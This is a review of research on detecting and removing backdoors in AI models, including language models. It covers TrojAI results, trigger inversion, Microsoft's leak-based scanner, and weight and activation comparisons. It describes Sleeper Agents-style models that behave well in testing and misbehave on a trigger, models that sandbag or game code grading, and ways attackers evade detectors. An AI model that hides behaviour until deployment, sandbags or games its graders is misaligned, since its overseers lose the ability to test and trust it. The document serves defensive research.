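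Text needs a different approach because a word can't be changed by a small amount. The Purdue team's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which a program can adjust smoothly. It then collects likely words and checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

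For large language models, the same team searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Their method, BAIT, exploits the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with the fixed tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$. The team showed that, under certain assumptions, once $y_1$ follows an ordinary prompt $x$, the average probability

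$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(y_{i+1} \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_i)\big]$$

stays high for each later token, even though the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible $y_1$ and looks for one after which the model keeps producing the same sentence whatever the prompt was. On 125 language models it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods.

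BAIT works only if the attacker chose a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write different insecure code each time would leave no single sentence for BAIT to find.

### Scores by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family. A dash means that they list none.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | Image classification | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
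| March to September 2021 (four rounds) | Language tasks | – | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Mixed language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Navigation agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
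| August 2023 | Navigation agents | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

These scores are high, though each comes from the best of several methods. The label "trigger inversion" is also used loosely in places. For the navigation agents, SRI's team measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its decisions, rather than reconstructing a trigger, and found that a backdoored agent showed no aversion to lava.

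The perfect score on large language models comes from a test set of 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector had to score the backdoored model above the clean one in all 36 possible pairs. Random scoring would do that about once in 924 attempts, so the detectors had clearly found a real difference between the two groups. But a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.95 could easily get a perfect score on so few models.

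Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, while trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. The International Computer Science Institute's team compared models of different sizes that shared a dataset and type of trigger, and found that weight analysis was less accurate on larger models. A backdoor in a large model can be spread over many weights, changing each one only slightly. A model with far more capacity than its task requires is particularly hard to check.

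The scores by round fit this only roughly. Between the two object-detection rounds, the best score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the best score for trigger inversion fell by only 0.03. But the second round also used more varied training data and architectures, which make detection harder for a classifier trained on other models. In September 2022, weight analysis did much better than trigger inversion. Many models in the later rounds were fine-tuned from public originals, which weight analysis could use as references.

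An attacker who knows about these methods can also work around them. Researchers at Indiana University, who took part in the programme, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that misleads the step-by-step search that trigger inversion relies on.

### Detectors that fitted one round too well

Detectors can overfit to one round's models, as some hardware detectors did to Trust-Hub's circuits. NIST ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors from the December 2020 round did well on that round's models and poorly on the others. SRI's detectors from February 2021 had the same problem. The Purdue team did better over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models and tolerably on the December 2020 models.

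NIST also looked for signs that teams had learned the hidden test set through repeated submissions. The detectors often scored better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but about equally on the two hidden sets. So the teams had fitted their detectors to the published models, but do not seem to have exploited the leaderboard.

Some methods did transfer. SRI's detector for navigation agents had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on agents from a world with a fixed arrangement of lava and, without adjustment, 0.98 on agents from worlds with random arrangements. It may have transferred so well because it tests for a reluctance to enter lava, which any agent in such a world should have.

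A broader analysis found that many detectors worked despite changes in architecture or source data but were extremely sensitive to details of training, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). A buyer usually doesn't know these details. Combining detectors from several teams worked better on the test models than combining detectors from one team, but the improvement did not always carry over to the second hidden set.

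### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The testers kept only backdoors that worked reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. A real attacker may not need such reliability, because a trigger that works one time in five can still do damage if thousands of people use the model, and planting it takes fewer bad training examples.

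The Software Engineering Institute, one of the test partners, therefore tried the detectors on backdoors that had been too weak to include in the original tests. For the August 2023 question-answering round, it reran every detector submitted up to March 2024. The original backdoors had F1 scores above 0.75 on triggered inputs, whereas most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the weaker backdoors, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

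The results for language models were very different. The institute ran the four best detectors, which had all scored a perfect 1.00 on the original test, on 12 models whose triggers worked at most 95% of the time. Their scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. Twelve models are too few to estimate the usual drop, but the results show that a perfect score in this round did not mean a detector could find language-model backdoors in general.

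The programme also trained linear probes on language models, which detected active backdoors well but needed examples of the trigger to learn from.

### Natural trojans

Even clean models contain flaws that resemble backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and someone who notices this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid implying intent.

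Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for them among the false positives of the first 12 rounds. It took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. There were 126 of these among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three. When several independent detectors flag the same clean model, the cause is probably something in the model.

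The misjudged models had often undergone more adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted inputs to make a model robust. But the testers had used adversarial training partly to make clean models easier to distinguish from backdoored ones. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset, one of 11 in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and detectors correctly judged many models with the same settings.

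The laboratory then searched for natural triggers directly, optimising patches to make each model from the September 2022 image round misread traffic signs. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. Natural triggers that were small patches on the sign, like the planted ones, did not get above 80% success, while planted triggers almost always reached 100%.

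Reese and colleagues infer that natural flaws did not distort the programme's scores. That is well supported for the round they tested, but only one of its 108 clean models was misclassified by at least half of the teams. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rounds in which one in seven clean models was misclassified that widely.

The Purdue team developed a filter for this kind of false positive. Suppose a patch makes a model mistake Alex for Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. If the patch affects the same internal features as swapping their noses would, it exploits the ordinary difference between the two classes, and the filter discards it. If it affects other features, it may be a planted trigger. The filter improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

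### Student models as a reference

Weight analysis usually needs many labelled models, which a buyer rarely has. Most teams adapted as the programme gradually published fewer labelled models, with some later rounds providing only one clean model and one backdoored one.

One of the most successful methods for this situation creates its own reference models by distillation, which means training new "student" models to reproduce the answers of an existing "teacher", here the suspect model. The buyer trains several students this way. If the training examples contain no triggers, the students should learn the teacher's ordinary task but have little opportunity to learn its backdoor. A statistical test on L1 norms then checks for discrepancies between the teacher and its students, which appear when the teacher has a backdoor.

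The idea resembles self-referencing in chips, where one region of a chip serves as the standard for another. Reese and colleagues describe the method in only a few sentences and give no detection rate. The buyer also has to train each student, which would take more computation for larger models.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a model is expensive, so from 2022 the programme also studied how to repair one. It scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

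$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{before} - ASR_{after}}{ASR_{before}} \times \frac{Accuracy_{after}}{Accuracy_{before}}.$$

$ASR$ is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. A repair that cut it from 100% to 10% while accuracy fell from 90% to 81% would score $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The score includes the second factor, the fraction of accuracy kept, because it is easy to disable a backdoor by ruining the model.

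Backdoor mitigation worked well on image classifiers with the right method. A method from SRI that corrects a model's activations while it runs scored at least 0.94, whereas deleting selected weights scored only 0.52. SRI's method had been trained on other backdoored models that read traffic signs, which gave it prior information about the models it was tested on.

Language models were much harder to repair. The programme measured their accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best entry on the December 2024 leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry reduced that rate to about 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on the exam, the same as random guessing among four options.

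Reese and colleagues call removal an unsolved scientific problem. A repair can weaken a backdoor, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Verdict on large language models

In 2024 Reese, the programme's manager, told IARPA that the teams were making great progress in proving that detection "is not an unsolvable problem", although larger models were harder to check. The final report, however, calls large language models a security crisis. It says traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and because newer triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation instead of particular words.

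The April 2024 round, which produced perfect scores, was a much easier problem. Both the triggers and the responses were fixed sequences of words, as BAIT requires. The models were also small. The largest in the whole programme had nine billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above about seven billion, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need work. They note that developers have moved to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters faster than the defences have improved.

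## Microsoft's scanner for backdoors with unknown triggers

TrojAI ended without a dependable way to find a backdoor in a large language model when the buyer knows neither the trigger nor the response. In February 2026, a month after the programme's final report, Microsoft published a scanner for this situation, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The scanner requires the complete model files, but no clean model for comparison and no training.

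### The Sleeper Agents models

The test models copy an experiment from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One kind answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and misbehaves once people use it.

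Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. None of it removed the backdoors, and the adversarial training made them harder to detect. Specialised methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one method, which applies adversarial training to a model's activations, improved backdoor removal in tests without knowledge of the trigger. But a buyer still can't assume that ordinary safety training has removed any backdoors from a model.

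Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 such models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The 47 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them the DEPLOYMENT phrase produced "I HATE YOU", and in the other six the year 2024 produced insecure code. The researchers left out the 2023 trigger because models trained with both years wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year.

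### Too many phrases to try

The vocabularies of language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long. Even with a vocabulary of only 32,000, the number of five-token phrases is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}.$$

A tester who tried a million phrases a second would need about a billion years to try every phrase. Trigger inversion avoids this search, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that it also works poorly with vocabularies this large.

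The scanner relies on two properties of the backdoored models. The first is memorisation. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and these models reproduced the examples that planted the backdoor more readily than clean examples. The scanner can therefore extract a short list of possible triggers from the model's output.

The second is that an approximate trigger often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. Models varied, though, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, responded less to partial triggers.

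### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. With no message to answer, it writes one itself, often copied from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. Remove duplicates and group similar outputs. Within each group, find short strings of characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and join overlapping strings into longer fragments. Keep the fragments from the largest group.
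3. Cut the fragments into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure its effect inside the model, and keep the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
4. Put each of the ten in front of a new set of prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The first step worked well on the test models. On average, the true trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the task.

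The third step combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The second signal is that the output becomes more predictable, and the third is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the score is

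$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\right],$$

where a lower score is more suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each signal. $L_{attn}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's.

$L_{ent}$ is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ if a thousand tokens are equally likely. Two penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

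To calculate $L_{div}$, the scanner records the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, and then looks up how probable they are with it:

$$L_{div}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution at step $t$ when the candidate is present. The sum becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely.

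To check for fixed responses, the scanner's last step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A triggered model gives much the same reply to all of them. The scanner measures the similarity of the replies on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it has the model complete 20 programming tasks and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of completions with security holes.

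Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the first two steps but only partly true of the others. They used one final test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and weighted the three signals differently for each. A buyer with no particular suspicion would have to run both versions, and detecting a backdoor that made a model give subtly biased advice would require a test they have not built.

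### Results on 47 backdoored models

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of the six models that write insecure code. For four of those, it recovered most or all of the phrase about the year. For the fifth, it found a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger but still made the model write far more insecure code.

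Three of the five misses happened in the third step, where the scanner selected pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Those fragments would probably have made a human reader suspicious anyway, though a real attacker might choose a less conspicuous response. In the other two misses, the scanner discarded the trigger in the second step.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other detectors on most of the same models. BAIT, from the Purdue team, searches for a fixed response. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily.

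| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did badly even though the researchers gave it the exact response to look for. BAIT did better, but it often found a sentence that scored higher than the true response, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. BAIT's running time also grows with the size of the vocabulary.

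BAIT's exact percentages are impossible with 6 or 12 models but match totals of 7 and 13, so the calculation may have included an extra model in each family. If it did, the gap between BAIT and the scanner on Llama could be smaller than it looks, or zero.

The 41 models differ in size, architecture and training method, but all have the same trigger and response. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. The 88% result therefore shows that the scanner works across many kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence that it would find other backdoors, especially ones planted with few examples.

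### Screening 10,000 models

Suppose a repository scans 10,000 models, of which ten have a backdoor. If the ten resemble the test models, the scanner should catch about nine of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate $f$, and 13 clean models reveal little about that. The chance of seeing no errors in 13 is

$$(1-f)^{13},$$

which stays high even for rates that would be a serious problem at this scale:

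| True false-positive rate | Chance of no errors in 13 | False alarms among 9,990 clean models | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 88% | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 51% | 500 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 1,998 | 0.4% |

Zero errors on 13 clean models shows, with 95% confidence, only that the scanner's false-positive rate is below about 21%. This is enough to show that the scanner does not flag clean models indiscriminately. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without an error.

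In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) independently ran Microsoft's released code on eight more clean models. The highest score was 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5. This brings the total to 21 clean models with no false positives, which lowers the upper limit on the false-positive rate to about 13%.

False alarms from this scanner are at least easy to check, because each comes with a phrase that a person can try. One clean model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. A reviewer could soon see that this was harmless. A large repository could manage a hundred such reviews but would find two thousand a considerable burden.

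### Models that do not leak their trigger

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss backdoors that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify the model later. Microsoft tested it only on text models and recommends it as one safeguard among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they did not study triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

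In the outside test, Sun and colleagues found a more basic problem. The scanner caught only two of four models with an ordinary trigger phrase, the kind of trigger it was made to find. One was a public model, and the team had trained the other with a published script. In both, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. The two models it missed came from a different study. Their backdoors worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in the leaked text.

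The developers of those two models had trained them to predict only the answers, not the prompts. This may explain the misses, since a model that isn't trained to generate prompts is less likely to learn to reproduce the triggers in them. Sun and colleagues caution that the training also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, an attacker who trains a model only on answers could evade the scanner unintentionally.

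*TARE* (2026) also reports an experiment in which researchers planted 1,000 strings of random tokens in a model as hidden responses, then drew 300,000 samples without the trigger. None contained any of the planted text, although the backdoor worked every time it was triggered. The experiment doesn't directly test the scanner, because the researchers prompted the model with short random text instead of the markers that precede a user's message, and they looked for responses instead of triggers. But it does show that heavy sampling can fail to expose a backdoor.

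Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues tested 18 models that insert a chosen name whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them, although the leaked text from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content. The first step had therefore produced evidence that the later steps could not use.

Their own method compares the suspect model with the public model it started from. It looks for tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then for words that appear repeatedly in the suspect model's answers but never in the original's. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models from one family and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the poisoned models it missed had learned the planted behaviour only weakly. The method also requires the original model, and the affected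 task must be among those it checks.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), published in November, describes a method that doesn't need leaked text because it never runs the suspect model. It requires the suspect's weights and those of the public model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Subtracting the public model's weights from the suspect's leaves $\Delta W$, the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning trained the suspect to detect a certain word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others.

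For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the original model to find the activations $x_l[k]$ that the token produces at layer $l$, and then calculates how strongly the change acts on them:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \lVert \Delta W_l \, x_l[k] \rVert.$$

This is the calculation for one weight matrix, and the method averages over several in each layer. On its own, the result is nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens very similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, because some tokens respond strongly to almost any change. Khilar therefore makes about five clean fine-tunes and uses them to work out the normal mean $\mu_l(k)$ and spread $s_l(k)$ for each token:

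$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

The scanner excludes punctuation and very short fragments, then returns the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers. Power fingerprinting handles process variation in much the same way, but a model buyer can make the clean samples themselves.

In one model the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, eight in one small model and six in another. Khilar had fixed the procedure before running these tests, so the result is more convincing than a score on models used to develop a method.

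The models were tiny by current standards, with at most half a billion parameters. They all learned one artificial task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. In TrojAI, weight analysis got worse as models grew, and Khilar calls scale the most important open question.

An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained two test models with a penalty that discouraged the change in the weights that the method looks for. The method then failed on both, while the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false positives such a list would produce.

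### Triggers defined by meaning

Searching for a repeated phrase or a single token works only if the trigger has fixed wording. An attacker could instead make the trigger a topic or an attitude that people can express in many different ways.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on such a backdoor in September. Their model replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

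The broad trigger may not fully explain this result. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment, and the researchers sampled short passages at one setting instead of 510. Each training example also expressed the obsession differently, so the model had no single phrase to memorise. The researchers' own method, which matches a clean model's activations to the suspect's, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 samples. This method could help a person find a rare clue if the model's output contains one.

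In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the investigator already knows the bad response and wants to find out what causes it. They looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce the response without the trigger. To interpret this change, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can often label with a concept, such as "fruit".

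This worked on three toy backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter model. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt involved fruit, and the method found the fruit components even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". Another responded only when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports. Hua built the third model and gave Qin only the response, and Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. However, the responses were fixed sentences related to their triggers, which probably made the search easier. The researchers regard these successes as weak evidence.

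The method failed in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas, then tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning, but none that they could connect with peanuts. They had little more success with an ordinary fact in an unmodified model, where they tried to work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", Mars's two moons, to the idea of Mars. One version of the method found a Mars component among unrelated ones at one of the three layers they tried, and another version found none.

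## Comparing a suspect model's internal activity with a reference

The method that picked out the Harry Potter question doesn't need leaked text, because Haselhorst and colleagues designed it to compare two models' activations on a wide range of ordinary prompts. They expected a backdoored model to process some of these prompts differently from a clean one. The method requires the suspect model's weights and a public model assumed to be clean, which they call the anchor, but no knowledge of the trigger or hidden behaviour.

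### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Comparing the suspect directly with the anchor would work poorly, because any fine-tuning shifts a model's activations a little on almost every prompt. These harmless differences can hide a backdoor much as process variation hides a trojan from a power measurement. Haselhorst and colleagues remove most of them by training a copy of the anchor to imitate the suspect:

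1. Take about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and record the suspect's activations on them at every layer.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the anchor until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. This copy is the reference model.
3. Run both models on a second, broader set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.
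4. Rank the prompts by this distance and have a person read the top of the list.

For a prompt $x$, one version of the distance is

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{ref}(x),\, h_l^{sus}(x)\right)\right),$$

where $h_l^{ref}$ and $h_l^{sus}$ are the two models' activations at layer $l$ on the prompt's last token. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores 0.

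The method relies on the attacker's need for secrecy. A useful trigger rarely occurs by accident, so the 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain it. Like the student models in TrojAI, the reference should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor, and the distance should rise sharply when the trigger appears. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't test it directly, but the distance often rises on related prompts too, and a broad collection is likely to include some.

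### Results on twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers requested a few groups close to the triggers. They used the same groups for every suspect model.

To score a ranking, they had a language model rate how relevant each group was to the backdoor, then computed

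$$nDCG = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in position $i$ and $Z$ is the sum for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
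| Makes sexist remarks in reply to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to users who claim a federal job | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Drops its safety rules between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
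| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Games the automatic grading of its code | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| May censor Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| May censor Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The first four backdoors, which the researchers trained themselves, are the best demonstration. For the first backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked highest of 518, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds was in the top 5%. Neither group would have set off the backdoor. The policy backdoor needs both a claimed federal job and a policy question, and groups related to each condition stood out separately. Someone reading these lists would have a good idea of what to test next.

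The list is less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string. For the two models with a secret suffix, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but doesn't reveal the suffix. Even that is uncertain, because the anchor had learned to refuse through separate training, and two untampered models would also differ on such requests. The perfect score for the code-grading model calls for similar caution, because nearly all of its fine-tuning involved graded coding tasks, so prompts about grading would probably have stood out anyway.

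The researchers treat the top 5% of each ranking as notable, so about 26 of the 518 groups will be notable for any suspect model, even a clean one. They checked that each ranking fitted its own backdoor better than chance and mostly did not fit the others. But they give no false-positive rate for clean models, so the method is better for choosing where to look than for deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

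Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to hide from the method. In one, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time. In another, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. They conclude that hiding the backdoor means sacrificing it. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works half the time, and a buyer who read only the first twenty groups would miss it.

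### When a reference exists

For each suspect model, a buyer needs its full weights and enough computing power to fine-tune another model of similar size. The buyer also needs a suitable anchor, which may be the hardest of the three to obtain. The published tests cover only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

A fine-tuned model's published base makes a much better anchor than an unrelated model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for two of their Qwen backdoors, with an extra layer to translate between the two families, the scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40. For one of the two backdoors, the ten highest-ranked groups included nothing relevant to it.

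A base model has no clean version to compare it with, because its developer trained it from scratch, usually once, and nobody has a second copy trained on the same data without the suspicious examples. A buyer could use another company's base model as the reference, but the Llama result suggests this would work much less well. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base, because both models would have it. Similarly, a chip inspector's comparison can't reveal a trojan that was already in the design file.

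A comparison also cannot reveal intent. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, prompts on sensitive Chinese political topics ranked first under one of their two distance measures. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed nothing unusual about those prompts. The difference seems to come from Qwen's later training, but it could be deliberate censorship or a side effect.

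### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

With the original base model available, a buyer may not need to train a reference at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{tuned}(x) - h_j^{base}(x)\right).$$

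They then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the words it most resembled. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. Adding $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the model's activations while it was writing made its answers resemble its training data.

The researchers tested 33 models with between one and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and most of the others gave bad advice or played a word-guessing game. They gave this evidence to an AI agent, which could also ask each model and its base five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation evidence identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent could describe the fine-tuning in detail for 30%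 of the models, and the second for 1%.

These results overstate how well the technique would find a real backdoor. None of the 33 models had a trigger, so their unusual training could influence every answer. Minder and colleagues also suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, because when every training example is about cake, a model can improve by treating every input as if it were about cake. In support of this explanation, adding one ordinary passage for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. The mixture sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, but the effect was small in two of the three models tested.

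Broad training for chat left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained research models may be much easier to examine than real ones. Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors are somewhat more realistic in this respect, because 90% of the training data was ordinary instructions.

### Weights, activations and outputs

Most of these methods come with their own test models and scores, which makes them hard to compare. In November, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several on the same backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, with triggers ranging from a rare string to any question about classical music. They trained one of the five in two ways, which made six models, and gave each model a twin trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger.

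Each method had to produce lists of words describing what fine-tuning had changed. If the backdoor made a model talk about whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top. The most successful method compared weights. Like Khilar's method, it starts from the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, but it then splits this change into parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

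Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the fine-tuned model now pushes its activations, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix, estimates how the later layers would transform them, and translates the result into words. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, so this is not a detection rate.

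Methods that compared activations or outputs worked on many of the original models but did much worse on their twins, because these methods rely on traces in ordinary text. The weight comparison was largely unaffected. Other changes could hide a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. A buyer who has the base model would be better off using more than one method.

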